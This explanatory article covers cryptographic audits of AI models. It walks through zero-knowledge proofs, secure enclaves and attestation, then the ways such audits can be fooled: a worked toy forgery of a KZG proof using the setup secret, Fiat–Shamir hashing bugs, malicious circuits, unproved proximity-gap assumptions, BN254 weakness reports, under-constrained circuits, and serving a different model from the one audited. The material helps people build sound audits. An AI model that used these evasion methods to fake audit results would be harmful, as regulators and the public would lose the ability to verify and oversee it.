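# How verifiable AI audits can fail: zero-knowledge proofs, secure enclaves and the gap between verified and deployed systems

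## What a verifiable audit claims and how it is built

A verifiable AI audit produces evidence that an outsider can check without trusting the party under audit. In an ordinary audit, the auditor either gets access to the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, or relies on what the developer reports. Developers guard weights as trade secrets, and relying on their reports means trusting them. Auditors may also need to keep their tests secret, because a developer that has seen a test can train a model to pass it. Two tools can help make an audit checkable while protecting these secrets. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic proof that relies on mathematics to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A secure enclave relies on hardware to protect a region of a computer, or a whole virtual machine, so that the computer's operator should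 be unable to read or change its memory.

Suppose a developer wants to release a language model, and a regulator holds a secret test of 1,000 questions on dangerous knowledge. Each question has a short written answer that a program can compare with a key, so guessing rarely succeeds. The developer publishes a commitment, which is a short value that fixes the model without revealing it. The developer then claims that this model scores below 5% (at most 49 right answers) and that it is the model users get.

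The score and the promise about users need different kinds of verification. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, distinguish verifiable testing, which certifies that a reported metric comes from a committed model on a declared test, from verifiable inference, which certifies that one reply is exactly what the specified model outputs for one input. The regulator needs the score only once, but the promise about users has to hold for every prompt, and nobody outside the company can currently check it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes two ways the promise could fail. A routing service could secretly substitute another model to save money, or an attacker could tamper with the text on its way to the user.

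*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes the drawbacks of three simpler arrangements. The developer can publish everything and let others rerun the computation, but this gives up secrecy. Several parties can compute jointly without revealing their data, but by the paper's rough estimate, training even an eight-layer image network this way, with protection against cheating, could require 5 petabytes of traffic and $450,000 in network fees. Or both sides can give their secrets to a third party, but they need to find one that has the expertise and that they both trust.

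### Proving the score

The party that produces the evidence is the prover, here the developer. The regulator, who checks it, is the verifier.

The developer first commits to a model by feeding its weights into a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string, and publishing the string. Nobody can feasibly find a second file that produces the same string, so a later swap of the weights would be detectable. The developer has to commit before seeing any test questions, because otherwise it could tune the model to them first.

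Next, someone must translate the computation into a circuit, a set of equations that a proof system can handle. For the regulator's test, the computation runs the model on each question, compares the answer with the key, counts the matches and checks that the count is below 50. The equations use whole numbers that wrap round at a large prime, as hours wrap round at twelve. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues arrange the numbers in a grid and constrain them by requiring two cells to be equal, cells in a row to match an entry in a fixed table, or a polynomial in a row's cells to equal zero.

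Neural networks often need the larger of two numbers *a* and *b*, for instance. Numbers that wrap round have no natural order, so the prover supplies the answer *c* and the circuit constrains it:

(*c* − *a*)(*c* − *b*) = 0, with *c* − *a* and *c* − *b* both between 0 and 2^*N* − 1.

The equation forces *c* to be one of the two numbers, and the range condition, which the system checks against a table, forces it to be the larger. Take *a* = 3 and *b* = 7. An honest *c* = 7 gives differences of 4 and 0, whose product is 0. A cheat who supplies *c* = 3 also satisfies the equation, but *c* − *b* is then −4, which wraps round to a number just below the prime, far outside the table. Language models need many such steps. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) counts about 600 billion committed values and 700 billion table lookups for one text of 16,384 tokens (word fragments) and a model of 32 billion parameters.

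The witness consists of the private numbers that fill the grid, namely the weights and every intermediate result between question and answer. The circuit must also recompute the hash of the weights and compare it with the published commitment. Otherwise, the developer could fill in the weights of a different, less knowledgeable model.

Peng and colleagues give the general form, with a circuit *C*, a public input *x* (here the commitment and the threshold) and a witness *w*. The prover wants to show that it knows a *w* for which *C*(*x*, *w*) = 0. A key-generation algorithm takes *C* and outputs a public proving key and a public verification key. The proving algorithm takes the proving key, *x* and *w*, and outputs a proof π. The verification algorithm takes the verification key, *x* and π, and accepts or rejects the proof. It does not take *w*, so the regulator can check the result without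 holding the weights.

A proof system needs three properties to be of any use here:

- **Completeness**: if the model does score below 5% and the developer follows the procedure, the check accepts.
- **Soundness**: a prover cannot, except with negligible probability, get a false statement accepted.
- **Zero-knowledge**: the proof reveals nothing about the witness beyond what the public input and the result already give away.

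Practical systems aim for a slightly stronger form, knowledge soundness, which requires the prover to hold a valid witness. Audits need this because many possible files share any given hash. A harmless model with the right hash almost certainly exists, so the regulator needs to know that the developer actually has one. An example of a "negligible" probability is the soundness error of 2^−103, about one chance in 10^31, that Solberg calculates for *Sable* under an idealised model of the hash function. That figure does not account for errors in the protocol or its code, which can still let false statements through.

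A zero-knowledge proof protects the developer's secrets but not the regulator's. The developer has to run the model on the regulator's questions to build the witness, so in the ordinary set-up the regulator must hand the questions over. If the regulator does this after the developer has committed to a model, the developer can't tailor that model to the questions. But the developer has then seen the test, so the regulator needs a new one for the next model.

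Writing a circuit by hand for a whole evaluation is laborious. A developer can instead use a zkVM, a virtual machine that runs an ordinary program and proves that it ran correctly. The zkVM's circuit describes the steps of a general-purpose processor, and the developer compiles the test program for that processor. The regulator then has to trust the zkVM's circuit, the compiler and the test program, and producing the proof usually takes more computation than it would with a circuit built for the task.

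### From ZkAudit to large language models

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues built ZkAudit, an early proof-based audit for deep neural networks. Earlier work had covered simpler models. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes one example, Confidential-PROFITT, which proves that a developer trained a decision tree under fairness constraints. In ZkAudit's first stage, the developer commits to its training data and weights and proves that the weights came from training on that data. In the second, an auditor sends any function *F* of the data and weights, such as the regulator's test, and the developer returns the output with a proof that it ran *F* on the same data and weights it committed to.

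The ZkAudit experiments used small image classifiers and a film recommender. Checking the recommender for unfairly low rankings of an item cost $0.42 at a precision of 5% and $10.59 at 1%. A copyright check over a training set of about a thousand flower photographs cost $108. An audit of how the recommender would have behaved if trained differently cost $8,456, because the developer has to prove the training twice. Proving one training step on one image took between 47.5 and 328 seconds, depending on the numerical precision, while verifying the proof took about 10 milliseconds. ZkAudit reveals the model's architecture and does not protect against poisoned training data.

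Training is harder to prove because it is long, stateful and often random. The regulator's claim concerns only the finished model, for which the overhead of proof has fallen fast. In September 2026, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) estimated that proofs of inference were five to ten years from readiness because the overhead for frontier models was orders of magnitude too high. In November, Anthropic and collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare released FlashProve, a prototype that proves that a particular model produced a particular reply. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that one H100 GPU proves about 110 tokens per second, and that a proof for a 1,024-token request takes up 18.78 MB and about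 17 seconds to check. The overhead against ordinary serving is about 72 times per GPU, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested.

At that rate one GPU could process 1,000 full-length requests in just over two and a half hours, which is little computing time for a one-off audit. Since the regulator holds the key, it could grade the replies itself, and the circuit would not need to include the grading. But according to Solberg, FlashProve's default policy checks only a single token, the model's top choice after a given text. An optional policy checks every token of a stored reply against a looser criterion, and neither covers sampling, the random draw by which a model usually picks its next word.

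*Sable*, Solberg's own system, covers whole replies, including token sampling and the point where the model stops. It takes 92.5 seconds to prove a 32-billion-parameter model's computation on a 4,096-token text, and a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation. The tradeoff is that its proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg intends Sable for models with public weights, and estimates that closed weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs.

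### Running the test in an enclave

With an enclave, the regulator relies on a chip whose basic protection is memory encryption. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes an encryption engine that encrypts data before they go into memory and decrypts them only when the computation needs them, which should keep them safe even from a compromised operating system. The regulator also needs to know which program is running, which attestation is meant to show.

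When the enclave starts, the platform computes a measurement, which is a hash of the code and configuration it loads. A secure chip then signs an attestation report containing the measurement, using a key that should never leave the chip. The regulator checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key and compares the measurement with the value it expects, which it can compute by building the same public code itself. To detect a replay of an old report, the regulator can also send a fresh random number for the chip to include in the signed report.

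*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a working audit. The enclave starts from a public software image, generates a pair of encryption keys and puts the public key in its attestation report. The developer checks the report, encrypts the model so that only this enclave can read it, and sends it. The auditor does the same with the test code and questions. The enclave hashes what it receives, runs the test in a sandbox so that neither the model nor the test code can interfere with the rest of the enclave, and releases a single aggregate result. A second signed report ties the result to the hashes of the model and the test, and goes into a public log.

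With an enclave, the regulator's questions can also stay secret, which an ordinary proof does not allow. Hashing the weights matters for the same reason as it does in a circuit. The platform's measurement covers the code that the enclave loaded at the start, but the weights arrive later, through the encrypted channel. The regulator learns which model was tested only because the code inside the enclave hashes the weights and puts the hash in the report.

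The prototype ran a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of secure enclaves. Nitro limited the memory and offered no GPU, so Schnabl and colleagues quantised the model's weights, replacing them with 4-bit integers. They gave the model 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge (MMLU), news summarisation (XSum) and responses to toxic messages (ToxicChat). They repeated the runs on ordinary processors without an enclave, and on a GPU with the model at 16-bit precision.

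| Set-up | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| No enclave, GPU, 16-bit model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

Schnabl and colleagues report that inference in an enclave costs 2.2 times as much as CPU inference and 21.7 times as much as GPU inference. By their own prices, however, 21.7 is the ratio between a CPU without an enclave and a GPU ($2.61 against $0.12), and the enclave costs about 48 times as much per token as the GPU. Little of this difference comes from the enclave's protection, which slowed the same four cores by about a tenth. The price doubled because an enclave needs a larger rented machine, and the rest of the difference comes from not using a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead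 as small as five times on GPUs that support enclaves.

If each answer in the regulator's test ran to 100 tokens, the whole test would take this prototype about fifteen hours and cost about $5.80, which is manageable for an audit. The loss of accuracy is a bigger concern. The copy that fitted into the enclave scored 7.5 points lower on general knowledge than the 16-bit model, though part of the gap may come from differences in how much text each set-up could take in. If the enclave holds a cut-down copy and users get the original, a test of dangerous knowledge could still make the users' model look safer than it is. The design includes an optional first step in which an enclave quantises the model and signs a report linking the two versions. This establishes where the smaller model came from, but not how similarly the two behave.

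To support the promise about users, the design also serves the model from an enclave. This new enclave fetches the earlier reports from the public log, runs only if the hash of the loaded model matches, and returns each reply with a signed statement that links the model, audit result, prompt and response. This adds overhead to every request. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for audits on demand, cryptographic checks on a sample for high-volume streams, and enclaves where the parties accept trust in hardware. By that advice, a zero-knowledge proof suits the audit score. The promise about users could rest on an enclave, if the regulator trusts the chip, or on proofs for a sample of live replies, which are feasible at a 72-fold overhead.

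Commercial practice is well behind the prototypes. Ansari found that, as of September 2026, three of four vendors surveyed (Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) offered some form of evaluation report, and none signed the results cryptographically. Google and Amazon sell enclaves as infrastructure, but neither exposed them through its model-serving interface. Ansari blames product decisions rather than missing technology for the gap, and expects two to three years of integration work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), however, holds that attestation on AI chips still needs research before governments could rely on it.

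### The audit as an argument

The regulator has an accepted proof or a valid signature and wants to conclude that the deployed model lacks the dangerous knowledge. That inference requires six premises.

1. **The machine ran the specified computation.** With a proof, this depends on soundness. With an enclave, it depends on the hardware keeping everyone else's hands off the running program.
2. **The specification expresses what the parties meant.** A machine can execute the wrong circuit perfectly. If the author of the circuit for the larger of two numbers forgets the range condition, every proof still verifies, and the prover can pick the smaller number whenever it suits.
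3. **The evidence comes from a genuine source.** An attestation report is worth something only if a real chip in good order signed it. For a proof, the regulator has to be sure that its verification key belongs to the agreed circuit.
4. **The secrets stayed secret.** This looks like a matter of privacy, but the score depends on it. A developer that learns the questions early can train the model to miss them, and anyone who extracts a chip's signing key can forge reports. Enclaves have leaked secrets before.
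5. **The audited model is the deployed one.** A developer could put one model through the test and serve another.
6. **The verified statement answers the question the regulator asked.** "Scores below 5% on these 1,000 questions" is a statement about a test. The regulator cares about what people can do with the model.

The argument holds only if all six premises are true. A regulator who was 95% sure of each, and who thought that they fail independently, could be only about 74% sure of all six. Later sections examine each premise in turn, then the assumption of independence.

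How much to doubt each premise depends on who might want to violate it. A hospital that rents a cloud machine uses an enclave to keep its records from the cloud company, which has little reason to attack its own customer. In an audit, the most likely adversary is the audited developer, which wants a low score, supplies the weights, builds the witness and often owns the machines. Schnabl and colleagues therefore assume an attacker who can copy the machine's memory, roll a virtual machine back to an earlier state and watch for side channels, which leak secrets through timing, memory traffic and other by-products of a computation. Their prototype was less exposed to such attacks because Amazon both designed the enclave and housed the machines. A developer with its own data centre can physically examine and tamper with the chip.

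The regulator may also try to take the weights, which is why the developer wants zero-knowledge proofs or encryption. Ansari treats the company that serves a model as a separate adversary from the one that trained it, able to subvert attestation or lie about which model is running. Ansari surveys twenty mechanisms, most of which already have commercial technology behind them, but rates none as adequate when a highly capable state runs the servers.

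## How a proof system can accept a false statement

The regulator's first premise is that the machine ran the specified computation. With a zero-knowledge proof, this premise rests on soundness, which depends on a theorem, unproved assumptions, and parameters that engineers choose to balance security against efficiency. Researchers have found failures in all three.

### Soundness error and bits of security

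Most modern proof systems turn a claim about a long computation into a claim about polynomials, because two different polynomials rarely take the same value at a random point. Suppose a model gets 2 answers right in the first half of a short test and 1 in the second. The developer stores these results as the coefficients of the polynomial *p*(*X*) = *X* + 2, using arithmetic that wraps round to 0 at 101, and commits to it. It then tells the regulator that both results were 0, which would make the polynomial 0 everywhere. The regulator picks a random *r* from 0 to 100 and asks the developer to reveal *p*(*r*). The regulator misses the lie only if *r* = 99, because 99 + 2 wraps round to 0, and this happens with probability 1/101.

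This probability is the soundness error, the highest chance of success that any cheating strategy can have. Two different polynomials of degree *d* or less agree at no more than *d* points, so a check with *q* possible values of *r* has an error of at most *d*/*q*. For degree one million and *q* near 2^254, this bound is about 2^−234.

If the regulator picks *r*, the developer has one chance to cheat. In most deployed systems, however, the developer computes *r* from a hash and can retry in private until it gets a value that lets a false statement pass. In the small example, this would take about 101 attempts. Cryptographers therefore measure security in bits. A system has *n* bits of security if the best known attack takes about 2^*n* operations. At 10^21 operations a second, roughly the rate at which the whole Bitcoin network computed hashes in late 2025, 2^80 operations take twenty minutes,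 2^100 take forty years and 2^128 take eleven billion years.

The theorem behind such a figure usually shows that anyone who could fool the verifier could also solve a problem that is assumed to be hard. That assumption rests on years of failed attempts to solve the problem. If it holds, parameters such as the size of the numbers or how many spot checks the verifier makes determine how many bits of security the system has. The soundness error that Solberg calculated for Sable is a figure of this kind.

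Even the theorem that a proof system is sound can be wrong. In 2018 Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company behind the cryptocurrency Zcash, found that Zcash's proof system published a few values that its designers should have left out. Anyone could use them to forge proofs and create coins from nothing. Zcash had used this system since 2016. The company replaced it in October 2018 and disclosed the flaw in 2019, saying that it had found no evidence of counterfeiting. It could look for evidence only in the movement of money, because a forged proof looks just like a genuine one.

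### Forging a proof with the setup secret

Many proof systems commit to polynomials with a scheme called KZG, which Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg published in 2010. KZG uses an elliptic curve, which is a set of points with a rule for adding them. Adding a fixed point *G* to itself *a* times gives the point *aG*. Computing *aG* is easy even for enormous *a*, but finding *a* from *aG*, which is called the discrete logarithm problem, should be infeasible on a well-chosen curve. The multiples of *G* start to repeat after a fixed number of additions, called the order of the group, which is 101 here.

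Before anyone can use KZG, somebody has to run a trusted setup: pick a secret number τ, publish the points *G*, τ*G*, τ²*G* and so on, and destroy τ. Let τ = 5, so that the published points include *G* and 5*G*. The developer can then commit to *p*(*X*) = *X* + 2 without knowing τ, by adding published points:

*C* = *p*(τ)*G* = τ*G* + 2*G* = 7*G*.

Later the developer may need to open the commitment, which means proving that *p*(*z*) = *y* for some point *z*. At *z* = 1 the value is 2 + 1 = 3, the total number of right answers. If *p*(*z*) really equals *y*, then *X* − *z* divides *p*(*X*) − *y* exactly. The developer computes the quotient *q*(*X*) and sends the point *W* = *q*(τ)*G*. The verifier checks that

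*C* − *yG* = (τ − *z*)*W*.

The verifier does not know τ either, but it can test this equation with a pairing, a function of two points that lets it check one multiplication of hidden numbers. For the true total, *q*(*X*) = (*X* + 2 − 3)/(*X* − 1) = 1, so *W* = *G* and both sides equal 4*G*.

Now suppose the developer wants to report a total of 0. Dividing *X* + 2 by *X* − 1 leaves a remainder of 3, so no suitable quotient exists, and a developer who does not know τ is stuck. One who knows τ doesn't need a quotient, because rearranging the verifier's equation gives the answer directly:

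*W* = (*C* − *yG*)/(τ − *z*) = 7*G*/4.

Dividing by 4 in a group of order 101 means multiplying by 76, because 4 × 76 = 304 = 3 × 101 + 1. Since 7 × 76 = 532 = 5 × 101 + 27, the forged proof is *W* = 27*G*. The verifier computes 7*G* on the left and 4 × 27*G* = 108*G* = 7*G* on the right, so it accepts a score of 0.

The formula works for any *y*, and for any *z* other than τ. The forger needs to know *C* and τ but not the polynomial. In a typical KZG-based proof, polynomials encode the columns of the grid that contains the weights and intermediate results, and the verifier checks the circuit's equations using the polynomials' values at a random point. A forger who can open the commitments to any values can choose ones that satisfy the equations. The proof will then verify even if the circuit has no flaws and the model fails the test.

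To keep τ secret, organisers usually run the setup as a ceremony in which each participant multiplies in their own secret number. Nobody can reconstruct τ as long as at least one participant deletes their number. A 2023 ceremony for the Ethereum blockchain received more than 140,000 contributions.

A ceremony protects against a leak but not against a weak curve, because τ is the discrete logarithm of the published point τ*G*. In the example, anyone can list *G*, 2*G*, 3*G* and so on until they reach 5*G*. For a real group with an order near 2^254, the best general method takes about 2^127 steps, the square root of the order. If a faster method exists for a particular curve, an attacker can recover τ from the public points even if the participants carefully deleted their secrets. The attacker only has to do this once per setup, and then each forgery takes very little computation.

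Other systems based on elliptic curves have a similar weakness. Groth16, a popular system with very short proofs, has several secret setup values, which an attacker could recover in the same way. Bulletproofs needs no trusted setup, but a prover who can compute discrete logarithms can still open its commitments to false values. In all these cases, the attack undermines soundness. Groth16's zero-knowledge property does not depend on discrete logarithms being hard to compute, so the attack would let a developer lie about its model's weights but would not reveal them.

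### When the prover can predict the challenge

The check on *p*(*r*) works only if the developer has fixed its claims before it learns *r*. An interactive proof guarantees this, because the verifier sends *r* only after receiving the claims. To produce a proof that anyone can check at any time, designers use a method that Fiat and Shamir published in 1986. The developer hashes everything it has sent so far and uses the output as *r*. Since a good hash function's output is unpredictable, the developer should be no better off than if a verifier had drawn *r* at random.

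The most common mistake is to leave something out of the hash. Suppose the software hashes the commitment to *X* + 2 but not the claimed results, and the hash gives *r* = 2. The developer then knows that its claims need to give *p*(2) = 4. It can claim 0 right answers in the first half and 2 in the second, since 0 + 2 × 2 = 4, and report a total of 2 instead of 3. A proof with thousands of free values offers far more ways to cheat, because the values have to satisfy only one equation.

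In April 2022 the security firm Trail of Bits disclosed a group of such bugs under the name Frozen Heart, a loose acronym for "forging of zero-knowledge proofs". They affected several independent implementations of Bulletproofs and of PlonK, a widely used proof system. Some programmers had copied the mistake from the original Bulletproofs paper, which described the hashing step incorrectly. *Weak Fiat–Shamir Attacks on Modern Proof Systems* (Dao, Miller and colleagues, 2023) surveyed open-source code and found 36 implementations with the same kind of flaw, across 12 proof systems. In April 2025 developers of the Solana blockchain patched another such bug, which would have let an attacker forge proofs about confidential token balances.

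Once somebody notices these bugs, they are easy to fix by hashing the missing values. But *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, January 2025) describes an attack that works even when programmers implement the Fiat-Shamir transformation exactly as specified. In *Attacks on Fiat-Shamir transformation (Pseudorandom Oracles based on Hash Functions)*, a post to a cryptographers' mailing list, Dillinger (2025) summarized the result as letting an attacker "prove" knowledge that it does not have.

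The target was proofs based on the GKR protocol, named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum. GKR suits neural networks because it handles a computation layer by layer, from the outputs back to the inputs. Systems that use it include zkCNN, an early one for image classifiers, and DeepProve, a newer one that also covers language models. The verifier starts by choosing a random point *r* and comparing the claimed outputs with the real ones at that point, much as in the example with *X* + 2.

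With Fiat–Shamir, *r* comes from hashing the public values and the prover's commitment to its witness. A circuit can perform the same steps, and Khovratovich and colleagues built one that commits to its own witness and computes *r* while it is still running. It then produces outputs that differ from the claimed ones but agree with them at *r*. After that, the prover can follow the protocol honestly. The attack works for any hash function, but the malicious circuit has to be built for that function.

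Cryptographers had known since the early 2000s that Fiat–Shamir could fail in this way, but their only examples were protocols designed to fail. The new attack works on a protocol used in practice, but only if the proof is non-interactive, the circuit is deep enough to compute the commitment and the hash, and the cheat has some control over the circuit. A regulator that writes a simple circuit itself and fixes it in advance is therefore fairly safe. One that accepts the developer's circuit is at greater risk, because Khovratovich and colleagues also showed that for any circuit and any desired output, a cheat can build a second circuit that computes exactly the same function but for which it can "prove" that output. Testing the circuit on sample inputs would not reveal the difference.

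One repair is to derive the challenges with a hash function too complex for the circuit to compute. In an AI audit, the circuit already has to hash the model's weights, so the designers would need a separate hash function for the challenges that takes much more computation. *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (Arnon and Yogev, 2025) proposes adding a new type of proof-of-work to each challenge. It proves in an idealised model that this stops the known type of attack, but leaves open whether some other type would succeed.

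If an audit only has to convince one regulator, it is simpler to drop Fiat–Shamir and have the regulator send random challenges while the developer builds the proof. The developer can then no longer predict a challenge or retry in private, so even an error of 2^−40 might be acceptable. However, anyone else who relies on the record, including the public and foreign governments, would have to trust that the regulator chose the challenges fairly. Live challenges would also not stop somebody who knows τ, because the forged opening works for any challenge.

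### Hash-based proofs and an assumption that failed

Hash-based proof systems, such as STARKs, don't use elliptic curves. The prover evaluates its polynomial at many points and commits to the resulting table with a tree of hashes. These systems have no secret setup and no discrete logarithm for an attacker to compute. But the verifier must check that the table comes from a polynomial of low degree, which it does by looking at a few random entries.

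Suppose the honest prover's polynomial has degree below *d* and the table has *n* entries. The rate is the ratio ρ = *d*/*n*. If a cheating prover's table differs from every low-degree polynomial in at least a fraction δ of its entries, a single spot check misses the problem with probability at most 1 − δ, and *t* checks all miss it with probability at most (1 − δ)^*t*. To save work, the prover first merges many tables into one by adding them with random weights. This is safe only if merging bad tables almost never produces a good one, a property cryptographers call a proximity gap.

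Ben-Sasson and colleagues proved in 2020 that the property holds for δ up to about 1 − √ρ. Many designers assumed that it holds almost up to 1 − ρ, which would double the bits of security each check provides. With a rate of 1/4, a check misses with probability 1/2 on the proved bound and 1/4 on the conjectured one. Leaving aside smaller terms, a system therefore needs 128 checks to reach 128 bits on the proved bound and 64 on the conjectured one. Designers preferred 64 because each check adds data to the proof. On the proved bound, 64 checks give about 64 bits, which the Bitcoin network's computing power would exhaust in a fraction of a second.

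In November 2025 several teams showed that the conjecture fails in its strongest form. *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures*, by Crites and Stewart, disproved several versions that proof systems relied on and proposed weaker ones. Goyal and Guruswami proved that the property does hold almost up to 1 − ρ for tables with randomly chosen evaluation points, but deployed systems use regularly spaced points because these make the prover much faster.

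Nobody used these results to forge a proof. The counterexamples lie close to the 1 − ρ limit, and a designer can avoid them by adding a few checks. But the property may or may not hold in the wide range between the limit and the proved bound, and many systems had set their parameters in that range.

The Ethereum Foundation, which supports Ethereum's development, responded by changing its targets. It wants zkVMs to prove that Ethereum's blocks are valid, so a soundness failure could cost a lot of money. According to cryptonewz, in July 2025 it aimed to prove at least 99% of blocks within 10 seconds, on hardware costing about $100,000, at 128-bit security. By 18 December developers had met the speed target, and the foundation turned to soundness. It asked for 100 bits of provable security by the end of May 2026 and 128 by the end of that year. Provable security can't rely on the unproved conjectures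 about proximity gaps, but the calculation still treats the hash function as ideal.

An AI regulator could adopt the same rule. Proofs would be longer and the prover would need some extra time, but this matters much less for a one-off audit than for a blockchain that produces a block every 12 seconds.

### The BN254 warning of December 2026

BN254 is an elliptic curve that supports pairings. It became the standard choice for proofs on Ethereum, where the fees for checking them are low. Its designers aimed for 128 bits of security. The pairing that makes KZG possible also gives an attacker a second way to look for τ, because it converts a discrete logarithm on the curve into one in a finite field with *p*^12 elements, where *p* is a 254-bit prime. In such fields, the number field sieve, a method related to the best algorithm for factoring large numbers, is far faster than a general search.

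In 2016 Kim and Barbulescu presented a better version of the sieve. According to IETF's *Pairing-Friendly Curves* (2026), it applies when the exponent is a product of two numbers with no common factor, and BN254's exponent is 12, or 3 × 4. The IETF draft therefore puts BN254's security at no more than 100 bits. Zellic's *BN254 security level*, part of a security review, estimates about 102 bits and notes that Zcash moved to another curve, BLS12-381, for this reason. A drop from 128 bits to 100 reduces the computation needed for an attack by a factor of about 270 million. An attack would still have taken decades with the Bitcoin network's computing power, and many projects stayed with BN254.

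Three announcements in the first week of December 2026 made its position look much worse. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand quantum computers. The agency explained that AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). It did not name the systems. In a joint statement with two other US agencies, it added that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

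On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, do not affect the US government's new post-quantum standards, and pose no immediate threat to the public. They did not name any algorithm or disclose their methods. They now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Otto had connected the NSA's notice with Anthropic's papers on lattices, the mathematics behind the new standards, but the companies said that the weaknesses were unrelated to those papers.

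On 6 December Justin Drake and Antonio Sanso of the Ethereum Foundation published "A security warning about the BN254 curve", in which they wrote that "BN254 should now be treated as insecure, including against classical, non-quantum attackers" (quoted in CoinLab's *EF warns BN254 is insecure, urges Tornado Cash users to exit*, 2026). They advised users of Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of payments, to withdraw their money calmly over the coming weeks. Its contracts, which nobody can patch, held about $444 million. According to CoinLab, Drake said that one forged proof could drain the service and that an attack was within reach of well-resourced adversaries. Users of ordinary Ethereum wallets don't need to do anything.

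The two AI companies did not say in their statement whether BN254 is among the systems they found to be weak. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer whom Tsai quotes, guessed from the NSA's wording that common 256-bit curves such as P-256 are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had thought. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing. He advised assuming that anything using elliptic curves or RSA, an older encryption method, could be at risk (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*). That advice would cover BN254, but it is a precaution and gives no detail about any particular curve.

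Three sources give reason to doubt that an attack is practical today. CoinLab stresses that the foundation warned of a risk and that nobody has reported an attack on the curve. Basis Desk's *Ethereum Foundation* (2026) lists a formal account of the mathematical weakness as still to come. Halvorsen (2026), in *Buterin*, reports that nine Bitcoin developers said on 3 December that they knew of no concrete attack. However, they also said that they had no inside information, and they spoke before the warning about BN254.

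Tornado Cash also provides some evidence that nobody can forge BN254 proofs. Anyone with that ability could have taken hundreds of millions of dollars from it, and apparently nobody has. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a government or large company that could forge proofs might keep it secret. A false audit would also be much harder to notice than a theft that empties an account, because a forged test score would look like a good result for the model.

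The obvious replacement for BN254 is BLS12-381, which Ethereum's validators use to sign blocks. On the same day as the foundation's warning, Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin wrote that this curve was "maybe within nation-state reach, in any case no longer comfortably safe". Halvorsen notes that Buterin based this on unverified rumours. Rumours are thin evidence for a claim about mathematics, but Buterin also said that Ethereum had reworked its plans in favour of hash-based cryptography. EconoTimes' *Buterin Flags Nation-State Risk to Ethereum Validator Signatures* (2026) reports that the replacement for the validators' signatures and the deadline for the change are still undecided.

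### Which machine-learning proofs depend on BN254

Tools for proving facts about AI models differ widely in how vulnerable they are to accepting a false statement. This comparison is based on their designs as of 2024 and 2025, which some developers may since have changed.

| Tool | Purpose | What its commitments rest on |
|---|---|---|
| EZKL | Turns standard model files into circuits | KZG on BN254 |
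| Noir with its default prover | General language for writing circuits | BN254 and a companion curve |
| zkLLM | Proves the output of language models | BLS12-381 |
| DeepProve | Proves the output of neural networks | Hashes |
| RISC Zero and SP1 | zkVMs for ordinary programs | Hashes, with an optional final step on BN254 |

The optional final step in the last row wraps a zkVM's hash-based proof in a small Groth16 proof on BN254, because hash-based proofs are large and expensive to check on a blockchain. Anyone who can break the curve can forge the wrapper without a valid proof inside it. A regulator with an ordinary computer does not need the small version and can ask for the hash-based proof itself. The parties should first check that this inner proof is zero-knowledge, because in some systems only the wrapper hides the witness.

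The government's post-quantum standards cover encryption keys and digital signatures. They matter for the signatures on attestation reports, but none specifies a zero-knowledge proof, so a regulator has to choose a proof system itself. The most cautious choice at present is a hash-based system with 128 bits of provable security. It avoids the risks from weak curves and proximity-gap conjectures, but it still depends on a secure hash function and, unless the regulator supplies the challenges, a correct Fiat–Shamir step.

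The usual estimate of a proof system's security assumes that the prover knows no better attack than the published ones, so the regulator should also consider how much the developer knows. A regulator can no longer take that assumption for granted with Anthropic and OpenAI, which are among the companies that an audit of advanced AI would examine. Both hold unpublished findings about weaknesses in widely used cryptography. Both reported what they had found, and nothing suggests that either would forge a proof.

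Some proofs from earlier audits remain convincing after the elliptic curve they rely on is broken. A proof deposited in a public, dated log in 2024 is as convincing as it was hard to forge in 2024. Without a reliable date, the same proof could have been forged after the curve was broken.

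## How constraints can fail to match the program

A sound proof system guarantees that the prover holds a witness that satisfies the circuit. The regulator wants to know that the developer ran the test program on the committed model. The proof does not establish this if the circuit is under-constrained, meaning that its equations have more solutions than the program has correct runs. A developer that finds an extra solution can build a valid proof from it without knowing the setup secret τ or predicting a challenge. A safer curve or more bits of security would not help, because the extra solution satisfies the equations. The failure is in the second premise, that the specification expresses what the parties meant.

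The mistake is easy to make because a circuit's programmer has to write both code that computes the witness and equations that check it. A dishonest developer can ignore the code and fill in any numbers, so only the equations limit what it can prove. If an equation is missing, the honest code still fills in the right value, so every test of the honest software passes.

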